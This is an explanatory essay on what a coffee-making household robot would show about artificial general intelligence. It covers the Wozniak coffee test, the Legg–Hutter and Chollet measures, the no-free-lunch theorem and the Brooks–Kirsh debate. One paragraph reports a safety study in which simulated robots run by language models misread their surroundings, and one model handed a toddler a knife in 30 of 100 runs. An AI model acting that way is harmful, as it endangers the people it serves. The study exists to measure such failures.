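# Situated and abstract general intelligence: what a robot that does housework shows about AGI

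## Two meanings of general intelligence and the household test

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system whose abilities are at least roughly as broad as a human's. The term caught on in the late 1990s and early 2000s among computer scientists who thought their field had narrowed to programs that do one thing, such as play chess. They never agreed on how to recognise an AGI. One of the best-known proposals is the coffee test, in which a robot goes into a house it has never seen and makes coffee. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* (2024) repeated the popular version of the test, which holds that AGI will have arrived when a machine can do this.

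That version combines two inferences. The first is that a robot that makes coffee in a stranger's kitchen is generally intelligent, and the second is that if the robot is generally intelligent, AGI is here. Such a robot is no longer far-fetched. In September 2026 Brett Adcock (2026), who runs the robot company Figure, announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and that its robot was doing tasks in them without any new training. But the conclusion may not follow, because "generally intelligent" can easily mean one thing in the first inference and something much broader in the second.

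### The abstract and the situated sense

Abstract general intelligence is the capacity to learn and perform well in nearly any domain, whatever the body or setting. Luke Muehlhauser used this sense in a 2013 article for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies advanced AI. *What is AGI?* equates general intelligence with "the capacity for efficient cross-domain optimization" and links it to transfer, or success on objects, places, tasks or domains that differ from those in training. Muehlhauser's counterexample is a "Kludge AI", a bundle of the best single-purpose programs. It would beat people at a few tasks, and with more hardware its scores on different tasks might even rise together, much as human test scores tend to correlate. It would still lack general intelligence, since it might have no way to handle a problem that none of its programs was built for.

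Situated general intelligence is broad, flexible competence within a particular kind of environment and with a particular body. A cleaner who can put any flat in the city in order has this competence for homes, but that doesn't tell us whether the cleaner can do algebra. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) makes a similar distinction using three levels of generalization. "Local" generalization covers new examples of a known task. "Broad" generalization covers a whole category of related tasks, including situations the system's makers did not foresee. "Extreme" generalization covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything the system has met. Chollet reserves the word "generality" for the extreme level, measured against the range of human life, and places a robot that passes the coffee test at the broad level, with a fully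 self-driving car. This is a classification and not a finding, since nobody had such a robot to examine in 2019, but it shows that a serious writer on the subject can accept that a robot passes the coffee test and still not call it general.

A dog comes close to having situated general intelligence without the abstract kind. It finds its way through streets and houses and recognises people, but it will never learn chess. Charcoal Design's *An Unachievable Goal?* (2007), a blog post about robots and coffee, uses this example.

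The opposite case is a language model that handles a wide range of problems in text and is then given a robot to control. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models in six everyday scenarios, both as written hypotheticals and with the models controlling a simulated robot. In writing, the models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless. In the simulation, they often misread their surroundings, and one of them, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The experimenters were measuring safety and designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so this figure doesn't indicate how well such a model would do housework in general. The results do show that a model can be much more competent in text than in a room.

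Human intelligence mixes the two senses of generality, which complicates any definition of AGI that takes people as the standard. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) describes human intelligence as strongly general yet biased toward the class of environments in which it develops. It is less general than the all-purpose agent of mathematical theory but much more general than specialised software. Some psychologists would drop the abstract sense altogether. Alison Gopnik of the University of California, Berkeley, told *Scientific American* that there is no such thing as general intelligence, in machines or in nature, because different problems need different abilities and these can conflict. Young children, for instance, learn fast and flexibly but plan badly. If Gopnik is right, a household robot, like anything else, could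 only ever show one competence among many.

### From a prediction to a test

The coffee test began as a prediction by Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple. In July 2007 an interviewer asked him whether the age of intelligent machines was coming, and he answered that it was coming very slowly. Each robot might become good at a single job, he said, but "we never will see a robot that makes a cup of coffee". Charcoal Design quoted the interview at length a few days later, including his reasons. He said that a person who makes coffee draws on 10 or 20 years of learning how to walk through a house, open a door, take a wrong turn and go back, find the kitchen, and work out which object might be the coffee machine. Wozniak thought that no one could program all this and that a machine would have to learn it by watching people.

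The blogger was unimpressed, arguing that a machine doesn't necessarily have to learn a task just because the task is complex. The programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion, did the learning themselves and put the results into the machine. The post concludes that engineers could in time build machines that do whatever a dog does "without having to solve the really tricky problem of genuine AI". The post made this argument, which is the main objection to the coffee test, before the test was proposed.

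The test dates from October 2009, when Ben Goertzel and Itamar Arel gathered AGI researchers at the University of Tennessee to sketch a roadmap for the field. The participants wanted tasks that a general intelligence could do and a hand-coded program could not. The obvious candidate was the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a human in conversation, but critics thought it too hard and also beside the point, since it rewards fooling a judge. One participant proposed Wozniak's cup of coffee instead and described it in the Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting* as a "pons asinorum for embodied AGI" (AGI with a body). The Latin phrase means "bridge of asses" and is the old nickname for an early proposition in Euclid where weak students got stuck.

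In the roadmap, Adams and colleagues call the household test, earlier described as a bridge of asses, a "Turing test equivalent for embodied AGI". This comparison gives the test more weight. Students must get past the bridge of asses to go further in geometry, but doing so doesn't make them geometers. By contrast, many people think passing the Turing test settles whether a machine is intelligent.

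Muehlhauser's 2013 post lists four working definitions of AGI, apparently in order of difficulty, and puts the coffee test second, after a version of the Turing test. In this shorter wording of the test, the robot starts inside an average American house and has to identify the coffee machine, figure out the buttons and find the coffee. Muehlhauser writes cautiously that if a machine managed all this, "perhaps we should consider it to have general intelligence".

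The third test on the list is Goertzel's robot college student test, which a robot passes by enrolling in a human university, taking classes as people do and earning a degree. Goertzel (2014), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, still counts graduation among the fairly straightforward tests of human-level AGI, and finds measures of partial progress much more contentious. The last and hardest test is the employment test of Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, which requires machines to be able to do the jobs people are ordinarily paid to do.

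Muehlhauser leaned toward Nilsson's test, probably because it covers more than the coffee test. The Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reprints Nilsson's sample of jobs, which includes geographer, paralegal, roofer's helper and marriage counselor, and notes that one entry, "maid and housekeeping cleaner", already includes everything in the coffee test.

Wozniak came to accept the idea. Assembly Magazine reported that, at a later event, he challenged inventors to build a robot that could walk into his house in Silicon Valley and brew a perfect cup of coffee.

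### What the robot has to do

The roadmap version, which Adams and colleagues call the Wozniak test, goes like this:

1. The testers put the robot at the door of a typical house or apartment. The householder has agreed to the test but has no other connection with the team and no special knowledge of robots.
2. The robot rings or knocks, explains what it is there for, and goes in once the householder invites it.
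3. It finds the kitchen, and then the coffee and the equipment.
4. It makes coffee the way the householder likes it.
5. It serves the coffee in a different room.

The robot may ask questions, and sometimes must, since it cannot otherwise know how the householder takes coffee, but nobody may help it physically. Adams and colleagues also note that it may have knocked at the wrong door or be unwelcome. It has to follow a pointing hand and keep clear of the pets. If a part is missing, it should know or work out that a drip pot still works without its top but a percolator does not.

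Each of these abilities existed in some form in 2009. The proposers thought robots still could not combine them when no engineer had marked out the separate problems beforehand; the robot "has to find the problems as well as to solve them". Their standard was a ten-year-old, who they thought could make coffee in the vast majority of houses after a week of practice in various homes. The Foresight Institute post presents this as a guess. The published roadmap omits the words "I would guess", although nobody seems to have tested the claim with children in the meantime.

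The description does not specify how many houses the robot must manage to pass, how long it may take or how many cups it may break. One success in one house would be much weaker evidence than forty-five in fifty. Which coffee task the robot has done also matters. In *RobotAgentBench* (2026), a recent set of robot tasks, the cup and the beans are already at the machine. The robot places the cup, pours in the beans, puts the bag back, runs the machine and takes the cup out. This is real manipulation, but it covers roughly one of the five steps in the description. A report that a robot "made coffee" therefore doesn't establish that the robot found the kitchen itself.

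### How a robot comes by the skill

Adams and colleagues thought the test would be extremely difficult to cheat, for economic reasons. A team could load a robot with a database of every coffeemaker on the market, but it could not afford to program the arm movements for each one in every arrangement of counters, cupboards and jars. The Foresight Institute post also points out that a team that cared only about coffee would do better to build a coffeemaker into the robot. The only sensible way to pass would therefore be to build a robot that can learn, and such a robot could learn "any similar domestic chore". That phrase limits the argument more than its proposers may have noticed, because even if every step holds, a pass shows only a general ability to learn housework, which is general intelligence in the situated sense.

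Robot builders have since moved a long way from hand-coding. A robot policy is a learned rule that repeatedly turns sensor readings, such as camera images and joint positions, into the robot's next small movement until the task ends. A vision-language model is a general-purpose model that takes in text and images and was not built for robots. It normally answers in text, so it needs other software to turn its answers into motion. A vision-language-action model is a robot policy trained to turn camera images and instructions directly into movements. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) traces the breakthrough to RT-2, which Google made by training an image-capable language model to produce robot actions and announced in July 2023. When a company describes a robot's work in a new home as zero-shot, it means that the robot had no training on that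 particular place or task.

The training data often comes from people. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes a "robot puppeteer", Fernando Flores, who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee so that humanoid robots can learn the motion. The roadmap weighed hand-coding against general learning skills. Paying people to demonstrate chores in bulk is a third option, and it weakens the claim that only a general learner could pass at reasonable cost. How much depends on how well the learned skills transfer to new settings. A policy that has learned to pour one cup in one room will fail the test, while one that has seen enough kitchens to cope with a new one has learned something broad about kitchens, but perhaps nothing about anything else.

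### Sufficient, necessary, or evidence

People who cite the coffee test make three different claims with it, often without saying which.

One claim is that any robot that passes the test is an AGI. Chollet gives a general reason to doubt this. Nobody is born knowing chess, so we can safely infer that a person who plays well used a general ability to learn it. We can't infer the same about a machine, because its skill may have come from its designers or from a mass of training data. Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, has the same worry about giving machines any test made for people, since such tests assume that the test-taker shares the basic features of human intelligence.

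Past predictions also support the doubters. MIRI recalls that in 1958 Allen Newell and colleagues thought a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect, and that in 1976 I. J. Good expected a grandmaster-strength program to bring machine ultra-intelligence very near. Both were wrong. Muehlhauser adds that an AI scientist of the 1960s might well have mistaken a self-driving car for AGI, not imagining that Google would first map almost every road in high precision.

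Defenders of the test can answer that each house is a new problem, while chess is always the same game, so the test comes closer to measuring how a system acquires skills, and Chollet makes an exception for tasks of that kind. But his exception is for acquiring skills across a broad range of tasks, and two kitchens are much more alike than a kitchen and a law office.

Another claim is that a system that cannot make the coffee is not an AGI, however well it does elsewhere. This depends heavily on whether AGI is defined to include physical tasks, and definitions differ. Passing the test also depends on the robot's body, since a robot with a weak grip may drop the pot for reasons that have little to do with intelligence.

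The most modest claim is that passing is evidence. Another post, the Foresight Institute's *AI*, seems to intend no more than this when it treats the test as a simple way to sum up the "complexity and adaptability" that a machine would need. Probability theory makes the claim exact. Write G for "the system is an AGI" and C for "it passes the coffee test". Then

odds of G after a pass = odds of G before × P(C given G) / P(C given not-G)

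Passing is sufficient if P(C given not-G) is zero, and necessary if P(C given G) is one. Between those extremes, the strength of the evidence from a pass depends on the ratio of P(C given G) to P(C given not-G). Suppose someone gives a system a 10% chance of being an AGI and is sure that any AGI would pass. A pass raises that 10% to only about 18% if half of all lesser systems would also pass, but to about 85% if one in fifty would. The argument that nobody could cheat was in effect an argument that P(C given not-G) is small, and Flores's cups of coffee are a reason to think it has grown.

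The same calculation works with G standing for either sense of general intelligence. If G is situated general intelligence, confined to homes, passing in many unfamiliar houses is strong evidence almost by definition, because a robot without broad household competence would soon fail in one of them. If G is abstract general intelligence, the ratio depends on whether a system with only household competence could pass and whether machines that are good in kitchens tend to be good at other things, neither of which more coffee-making trials can settle.

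## Formal measures of general intelligence and the no-free-lunch theorem

If abstract general intelligence is a real property, someone should be able to define it precisely and calculate how much of it a machine has. The best-known attempt is *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and the AI theorist Marcus Hutter. *Universal Intelligence* condenses dozens of existing definitions into one and turns it into a formula: intelligence measures an agent's ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formula is relevant to the coffee test because it gives every environment a definite weight, and a kitchen is only one environment among many.

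### The Legg–Hutter measure

An environment, in this theory, is whatever receives an agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. A robot in a kitchen sends out motor commands and gets back camera images, plus a reward if the coffee arrives. Rewards are numbers, and the rewards in any one environment can add up to at most 1. The agent's overall score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

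where:

- π is the agent, meaning a rule that picks the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose rewards stay within the limit.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in μ, a number from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed general-purpose computer, the "reference machine". A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. A random string of the same length has high complexity.
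- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the total, which Legg and Hutter call the agent's universal intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, so Legg and Hutter could not weight them all equally. They gave more weight to simpler ones, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test answers 10, although a more complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging an agent's decisions across a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

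The measure gives specialists low scores. Deep Blue has a very high V in chess, but chess is a fairly complex environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue is useless in every other environment. Legg and Hutter compared it with a very simple learner that records which action has paid off after each observation and usually repeats the best one. This learner outscores Deep Blue because it picks up some regularity in a great many environments. They also thought it possible that some learning algorithms would score higher than a person, because much of the human brain deals with input from human sense organs.

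Nobody can compute the score exactly, because no program can work out K in general. Legg and Veness tried to turn the measure into a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). The theory is still used to describe where AI is heading. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, describes a continuum of machine intelligence that ends in "Universal AI", the theory's perfect agent. The report leaves forecasts about general robotics out of scope.

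### A kitchen among five environments

*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) replaces the infinite sum with a finite list of tasks, each with a weight and a score from 0 to 1. A similar list of five environments, with invented numbers, shows how the weights work. Robot A scores very high in the kitchen and close to 0 elsewhere, while system B has mediocre scores everywhere.

| Environment | K | Weight | A's score | B's score |
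|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 5 | 1/32 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Non-household 1 | 3 | 1/8 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Non-household 2 | 3 | 1/8 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Non-household 3 | 3 | 1/8 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Non-household 4 | 4 | 1/16 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

A gets about 0.03 from the kitchen and 0.02 from everything else, for a total of about 0.05. B's total is about 0.23. A would score higher than B on a household test alone, 0.95 against 0.5, but B has more than four times as much universal intelligence.

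If anything, a K of 5 is too low for a kitchen. A program that simulated a real kitchen, with its plumbing, pans and coffee machine, would presumably be enormous, so the kitchen's weight would be close to zero. On this measure, then, a successful coffee trial adds almost nothing directly to a robot's score and is at most indirect evidence that the score is high.

### The choice of reference machine

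K depends on which computer runs the programs, much as the length of a program depends on the programming language. A language with a built-in command for circles makes circles short to describe. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other by using a translation program, so changing the reference machine can lengthen a description by at most the length of the translator. Legg and Hutter expected this increase to be a small number of bits for reasonable machines. But K is in the exponent of each weight, so a change of four bits multiplies or divides the weight by 16.

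Suppose a different reference machine makes kitchens very easy to describe, so that the kitchen has K = 1 and the other four environments have K = 5. The kitchen now has a weight of 1/2 and the others 1/32 each. A's total rises to about 0.48 and B's to about 0.31, so A now ranks as more intelligent, although neither system has changed. With these scores, A overtakes B once the kitchen has more weight than the other four environments combined.

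Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change like this, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the reference machine was simple. Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the effect can be severe. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score but that no real computer could run. AIXI weighs every computable environment by its simplicity and always takes the action with the best expected reward.

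Their main construction goes as follows:

1. Pick any computable rule of behaviour, however silly, such as doing nothing.
2. Define an environment that behaves quite normally as long as the agent follows the rule. The first time the agent breaks the rule, the environment pays zero reward forever.
3. Choose a reference machine that gives this environment a very large weight.

An AIXI built on that machine will follow the rule unless it already expects almost no reward from doing so. It never learns that the threat is false, because as long as it obeys, it sees exactly what it would see in a normal world. This AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when measured with an ordinary reference machine. If the measure uses the rigged machine instead, an agent that does nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. The same is true of any other computable behaviour, such as that of a robot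 that only makes coffee. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

With a bad reference machine, a program that predicts a sequence makes only a limited number of extra mistakes, because it receives the next symbol whether or not it guessed correctly. But an agent observes only the consequences of the actions it takes, so a bad starting assumption can keep it from ever trying the action that would correct the assumption.

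This result supports the situated side of the argument. If the ranking depends on the reference machine, and nobody can say which machine is the right one, then the mathematics allows a person who cares mainly about homes to pick a machine on which homes are simple. That undercuts the appeal of the Legg–Hutter measure, which seemed to rank minds without favouring any species, culture or kind of place. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) treats the agent as part of its environment and uses that environment as the reference machine, which in effect makes the choice of machine local.

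The result is of limited help, though, because it gives no more support to kitchens than to chess or to doing nothing. The rigged machines are also very strange. In Leike and Hutter's construction, the program that describes the rigged machine on an ordinary one has to include the favoured behaviour itself, which would make it very long for a modern robot policy. They call such machines unnatural and hope that somebody will find a principled way to exclude them, but attempts so far have failed. One could insist that the reference machine have a short translation to some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard machine. All sensible choices may well put B above A, but this remains unproven, partly because nobody has defined "sensible".

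### The no-free-lunch theorem

The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published for optimization in 1997, seems to challenge abstract general intelligence more directly. According to *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), the theorem's several versions share the claim that no algorithm does better than any other when performance is averaged uniformly over all possible problems of a particular type.

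Three coin flips illustrate the no-free-lunch theorem. Suppose a predictor sees the first two flips and guesses the third. There are eight possible sequences. Two of them start with two heads, one ending in heads and the other in tails, and the same holds for the other three openings. Any rule the predictor uses is therefore right for exactly four of the eight sequences, so one rule can do better than another on some sequences only by doing worse on others.

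In a 2017 essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion, Chollet cited the theorem as proof that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) uses it similarly to argue against any definition of AGI as truly general. If the argument works, it supports the situated side, since competence in some particular kind of environment would be the only kind of intelligence.

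Critics noticed early that the argument is flawed because the theorem needs a uniform average, which counts a world where the future has nothing to do with the past as much as a world with physical laws. Legg and Hutter answered a version of the objection in 2007 by pointing out that their measure does not weight environments uniformly. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the theorem's assumption "absurd" for real situations because our world is "massively structured". The 2011 paper on Occam's razor proves that there is a free lunch under a weighting that favours simple problems, although the algorithms that get it are computable only in the limit.

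Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, replied to Chollet's essay in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). The reply quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who considered the theorem a trivial fact about random problems and thought that drawing conclusions from it about the limits of AI was "not a promising sign". Yudkowsky then works through an example with two ways of predicting a coin that may be biased. One is a fixed rule that always gives heads a probability of 0.73. The other is Laplace's rule of succession, which sets the probability of heads on the next flip at

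(heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2)

Before any flips, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 1/2. After four heads in a row, it gives 5/6. If a coin lands heads 73% of the time, the fixed rule, which always answers 0.73, is right from the start, but Laplace's rule catches up quickly. It gives 10/14, or 0.71, if 9 of the first 12 flips are heads, and 147/202, or 0.73, if 146 of the first 200 are. If a coin lands heads only 7% of the time, Laplace's rule gives 15/202, or 0.07, after 14 heads in 200 flips. The fixed rule still gives 0.73, which is worse than always answering 0.5.

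Laplace's rule is more general than the fixed rule because it does slightly worse on one coin and far better on nearly all the others. But it misses some patterns. If heads and tails alternate perfectly, its estimate stays near 1/2 forever, while a person spots the pattern after a few flips. Yudkowsky therefore puts the fixed rule, Laplace's rule and human beings in ascending order of generality. Solomonoff induction ranks above all three. It is an ideal method that can learn any pattern a short program could produce, but no computer can run it.

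The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't contradict this ordering. The methods do perform equally well on average over every possible sequence of flips, but if all sequences were equally likely, a thousand heads in a row would be no reason to expect another. In a world like that, a household robot would gain nothing from having found the mugs in a cupboard in a thousand previous kitchens. In the real world, that experience helps predict where the mugs will be in the next kitchen, so the theorem doesn't prove that general intelligence is impossible.

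Any learner still needs assumptions that suit its world. Chollet held a similar view by 2019, accepting that the theorem's "every possible problem" does not describe the problems of our universe and arguing instead that human intelligence is much narrower than it feels from the inside. People are very good at finding a short route through a modest number of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple procedure that always goes to the farthest remaining point. They can pack shapes together in two dimensions, struggle in three and fail in four. Chollet takes this as a sign that the human mind evolved for getting around on the ground.

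People disagree about how much structure different problems share, and the no-free-lunch theorem cannot settle this empirical question. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the learning problems people care about have a lot in common and that neural networks have built-in tendencies that suit them. If so, the assumptions that help with kitchens may also help with contracts and proofs, but they may not if kitchens mostly call for assumptions about friction, grip and where people keep spoons.

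Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that "this system is general" has no definite meaning until the speaker specifies which tasks, how often each one comes up, what counts as success, and how much computing, data and time the system may use. This is probably the most useful lesson for anyone running a trial. The coffee test as Adams and colleagues wrote it leaves most of these details open. Majumdar also proves that a tiny shift in the mix of tasks can mean a system no longer counts as general. The size of the risk depends on the kind of shift. Replacing 1% of the homes in a trial can lower a robot's success rate by at most one percentage point, which matters only if the robot was barely passing. A slight change to every home at once, such as dimmer light or stiffer cupboard doors, could lower the rate much more.

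### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet's 2019 definition takes account of where a system's skill came from. It equates intelligence with the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, given what it started with and what it has experienced. In simplified form, each task contributes

value × skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average over the tasks in the chosen range. Value is how much the evaluator cares about the task, and skill is the level of performance that the system reaches. The other three terms compare lengths of programs, as Kolmogorov complexity does. Priors are the share of a good solution that the system contained before training. Experience is the share that training supplied, counting only information that was relevant and still new to the learner. Generalization difficulty is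 the share that is still missing after training, if one starts from the original system and the simplest solution that worked on the training examples.

In another example with invented numbers, two robots both make coffee in 90% of unfamiliar homes, so each has a skill of 0.9 on a task with a value of 1. The first trained on demonstrations from thousands of kitchens. Its priors are 0.1 and its experience is 0.8, and little in a new home is unfamiliar to it, so the difficulty is only 0.1. Its score is 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.9, or 0.1. The second practised in a handful of kitchens, with priors of 0.1, experience of 0.3 and a difficulty of 0.6. Its score is 0.9 × 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.35. The success rate alone would not distinguish the two robots, but by Chollet's definition the second is more than 13 times as intelligent as the first.

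In Chollet's terms, the makers of the heavily trained robot can "buy" skill with data. The extreme case is a lookup table that stores a suitable action for every situation encountered so far and, in a new situation, uses the entry for the most similar old one. With enough entries, such a table could master any task for which data is unlimited, but almost nothing in it would carry over to another task. Unlimited data is harder to get for homes than for video games, because nobody can generate real kitchens at will. But a company can get somewhat closer by paying enough people to demonstrate enough chores. The definition is fair about repetition, at least, because it counts practice against a robot only if the robot needed it. If a robot has already learned all it can from its first hundred pours of a cup of coffee, the next thousand don't count against it.

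Chollet separates the system that learns from the "skill program" it produces, and locates intelligence only in the system that learns. A robot policy that stops changing before the robot leaves the factory is a skill program. When the robot copes with an unfamiliar kitchen, the credit goes to the training process and the engineers who designed it. A robot that learned the householder's kitchen on the spot, and was faster the second time, would have a better claim to intelligence of its own.

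Legg and Hutter would object to much of this. They wrote that they did not care whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic lookup table, as long as it succeeds in a wide range of environments. They also thought efficiency had no place in the definition, since nobody would call a rat with human abilities smarter than a human because its brain is smaller. Their measure does reward fast learning, however, because slow learners miss out on rewards. The heavily trained robot therefore scores poorly under both definitions, but for different reasons. The Legg–Hutter measure gives it full credit for the kitchen but a low score overall because it can do little else, while under Chollet's definition it scores poorly even if it is tested only in the kitchen, because it needed so much training.

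Chollet's approach also fixes a reference machine to measure program lengths, and someone must still choose which tasks to include and how much weight to give each. The difference is that this choice is explicit. Chollet chooses the tasks of human life and argues that a scale covering all possible minds makes no sense. Applying the same formula to household tasks alone would give a measure of situated general intelligence.

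*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a paper in dialogue form, accepts efficiency as one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it captures the whole everyday notion. There is evidence for Chollet's claim that equally skilled systems can differ in efficiency. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) surveys results on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), the test that Chollet built around his definition, and finds systems with similar accuracy whose cost efficiency differs by a factor of more than a thousand. But his definition concerns information rather than cost, and a system that is cheap to run may still have needed a great deal of data.

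Each ARC puzzle shows the test-taker about three examples of a coloured grid before and after some change. The test-taker works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a definition tied so closely to one class of puzzle may only measure aptitude for those puzzles. The mismatch is especially large for a household robot. Chollet deliberately left out inborn bodily reflexes such as grasping because he considered them too specific to be of interest, except for building an artificial human body. A perfect ARC score doesn't require a body, and a robot could score zero even if it keeps a stranger's house in perfect order.

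## Arguments that intelligence depends on body and surroundings, and the replies

Chollet left grasping and similar reflexes out of his measure of intelligence because he thought them too specific to matter. Another school of AI research holds that reasoning depends on sensing and moving, so a theory without them leaves out the hard part. If this school is right, a robot that keeps house has already done most of what intelligence requires; otherwise, it may have shown very little about abstract general intelligence.

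### Brooks's robots without a map

Rodney Brooks, the best-known member of this school, worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and co-founded iRobot, the company that developed the Roomba vacuum cleaner. AI programs of the time usually started from a description of the world in symbols, worked out a plan and then acted on it. In "Intelligence without representation" (1991), Brooks objected that people had already done the difficult part by writing the description. A robot has to find a chair in its camera images, whereas a planning program is given the fact that the chair is in the room.

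Brooks therefore built robots in layers, each of which linked sensors to motors by itself. One early robot had three:

1. The lowest layer kept the robot from bumping into things. With only this layer running, the robot stood still until somebody came near and then moved away.
2. The second layer made the robot wander, with a new direction every ten seconds or so.
3. The third layer picked out distant places and steered toward them, so that the robot explored.

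All the layers ran at once. A higher layer could override a lower one but did not replace it, so if the exploring layer broke down, the robot still avoided the furniture. No layer kept a map. Brooks held that the world is its own best model, since a robot that needs the position of a wall can look again. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, describes how such a robot might collect drink cans. The module that moves the hand takes over when the image stops moving and a streak of red appears, and no part of the robot has a concept of a can.

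Brooks argued, partly from evolution, that researchers should build machines with the abilities of insects before attempting human reasoning. Evolution took billions of years to produce animals that could sense their surroundings and move around in them, but very little time after that to produce language and expert knowledge. He inferred that reasoning must be fairly simple once a creature can cope with the physical world. But how long evolution took to produce an ability depends partly on how much animals needed it, not only on how hard it was to produce. And even if reasoning came easily to creatures with bodies, a machine without a body might still achieve it another way.

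In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) describes his group's aim as building robots that are both "situated" and "embodied". A situated system responds to the current state of the world rather than to a description of it, and an embodied system has a physical body. A system can have one property without the other. An airline's booking system is situated because it responds to real requests all day, but it has no body. A factory robot that sprays paint is embodied, but it may repeat the same motions whatever is in front of it. Neither property implies a broad range of abilities, so a robot can have both and still do only one thing.

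### Kirsh on tea and midnight snacks

Kirsh replied to Brooks in the same volume of the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. He took Brooks to claim that 97% of human activity needs no concepts. He used "concept" to mean the ability to find what several things have in common and to consider whether it might be true of something else. A person with the concept of red can see what red apples share with red paint and imagine a red door.

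Kirsh conceded that much of human activity might be like a jigsaw puzzle, which takes a lot of looking but hardly any thinking. A piece that fits now never spoils a later move, and a player who is unsure about a piece can try it and see whether it fits. The situation contains enough information to settle what to do next. Kirsh thought engineers should find out how much of human activity works this way.

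His objection was that situations in ordinary life often don't contain enough information. A person often has to predict what somebody else will do, prepare for something out of sight, follow a new recipe, or rearrange a refrigerator to make room for a pot. To make tea for guests, one has to count them, make sure there are enough cups and biscuits, and stack the tray so that nothing falls off on the way to the parlour. A robot like Brooks's could do the pouring and stirring, but somebody has to organise the rest.

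Kirsh also considered what a household robot would need in order to make a midnight snack. A simple robot could open the refrigerator and pick something according to whether hunger or thirst was stronger. That works until the owner cares about taste, diet and appearance all at once, or would rather skip breakfast and have a five-course lunch. The robot then has to weigh the options, including ones that aren't in the refrigerator. It also has to recover when things go wrong. A radio repairman whose usual fixes fail will reason about how the radio works, but a robot that can respond to failure only by trying a simpler behaviour will soon run out of things to try.

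The coffee test, as Adams and colleagues wrote it, covers much of Kirsh's list, from asking about the householder's taste to coping with a missing part. A simplified version, with the cup and beans already at the machine, covers almost none of it. A robot could probably do that version the way a person does a jigsaw.

Kirsh makes a strong case that housework needs concepts, but his case is weaker on how much of it needs them. He rejected the idea that a robot could use a table listing the right grasp for every shape, because the table would also have to cover hardness, smoothness and weight and would be enormously complex. A neural network trained on a great many recorded grasps is roughly a compressed version of that table, and nobody has to write it out. Kirsh allowed that a system might have concepts without any identifiable symbols inside it, so the success of neural networks doesn't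 refute him, but it makes it harder to tell by watching a robot whether it reasoned its way through a chore or had seen enough similar ones.

### An elder-care robot as a test of AGI

In 2018, Brooks proposed in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test* to replace the Turing test with two jobs that demand broader competence. One, far harder than making coffee, is for a robot to look after an ageing man in his own home for ten or twenty years.

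The robot has to pick things up off the floor and know that a used tissue and a sock need different treatment. It cooks, and judges what Rodney ought to be eating. It helps him in and out of bed and eventually in the bathroom, which means lifting a frail person who may not cooperate. Much of the difficulty is social. The robot has to recognise visitors from slight evidence, such as the clothes of someone who left the room a minute ago. It might whisper to Rodney's daughter that he is cranky today and explain why. It has to stop treating his grandchild as a baby as the child grows up. When Rodney starts to forget nouns, it has to work out what he is trying to say. If it notices that his pyjamas are wet and he asks it not to tell his children or his doctor, it has to decide whether to keep the secret.

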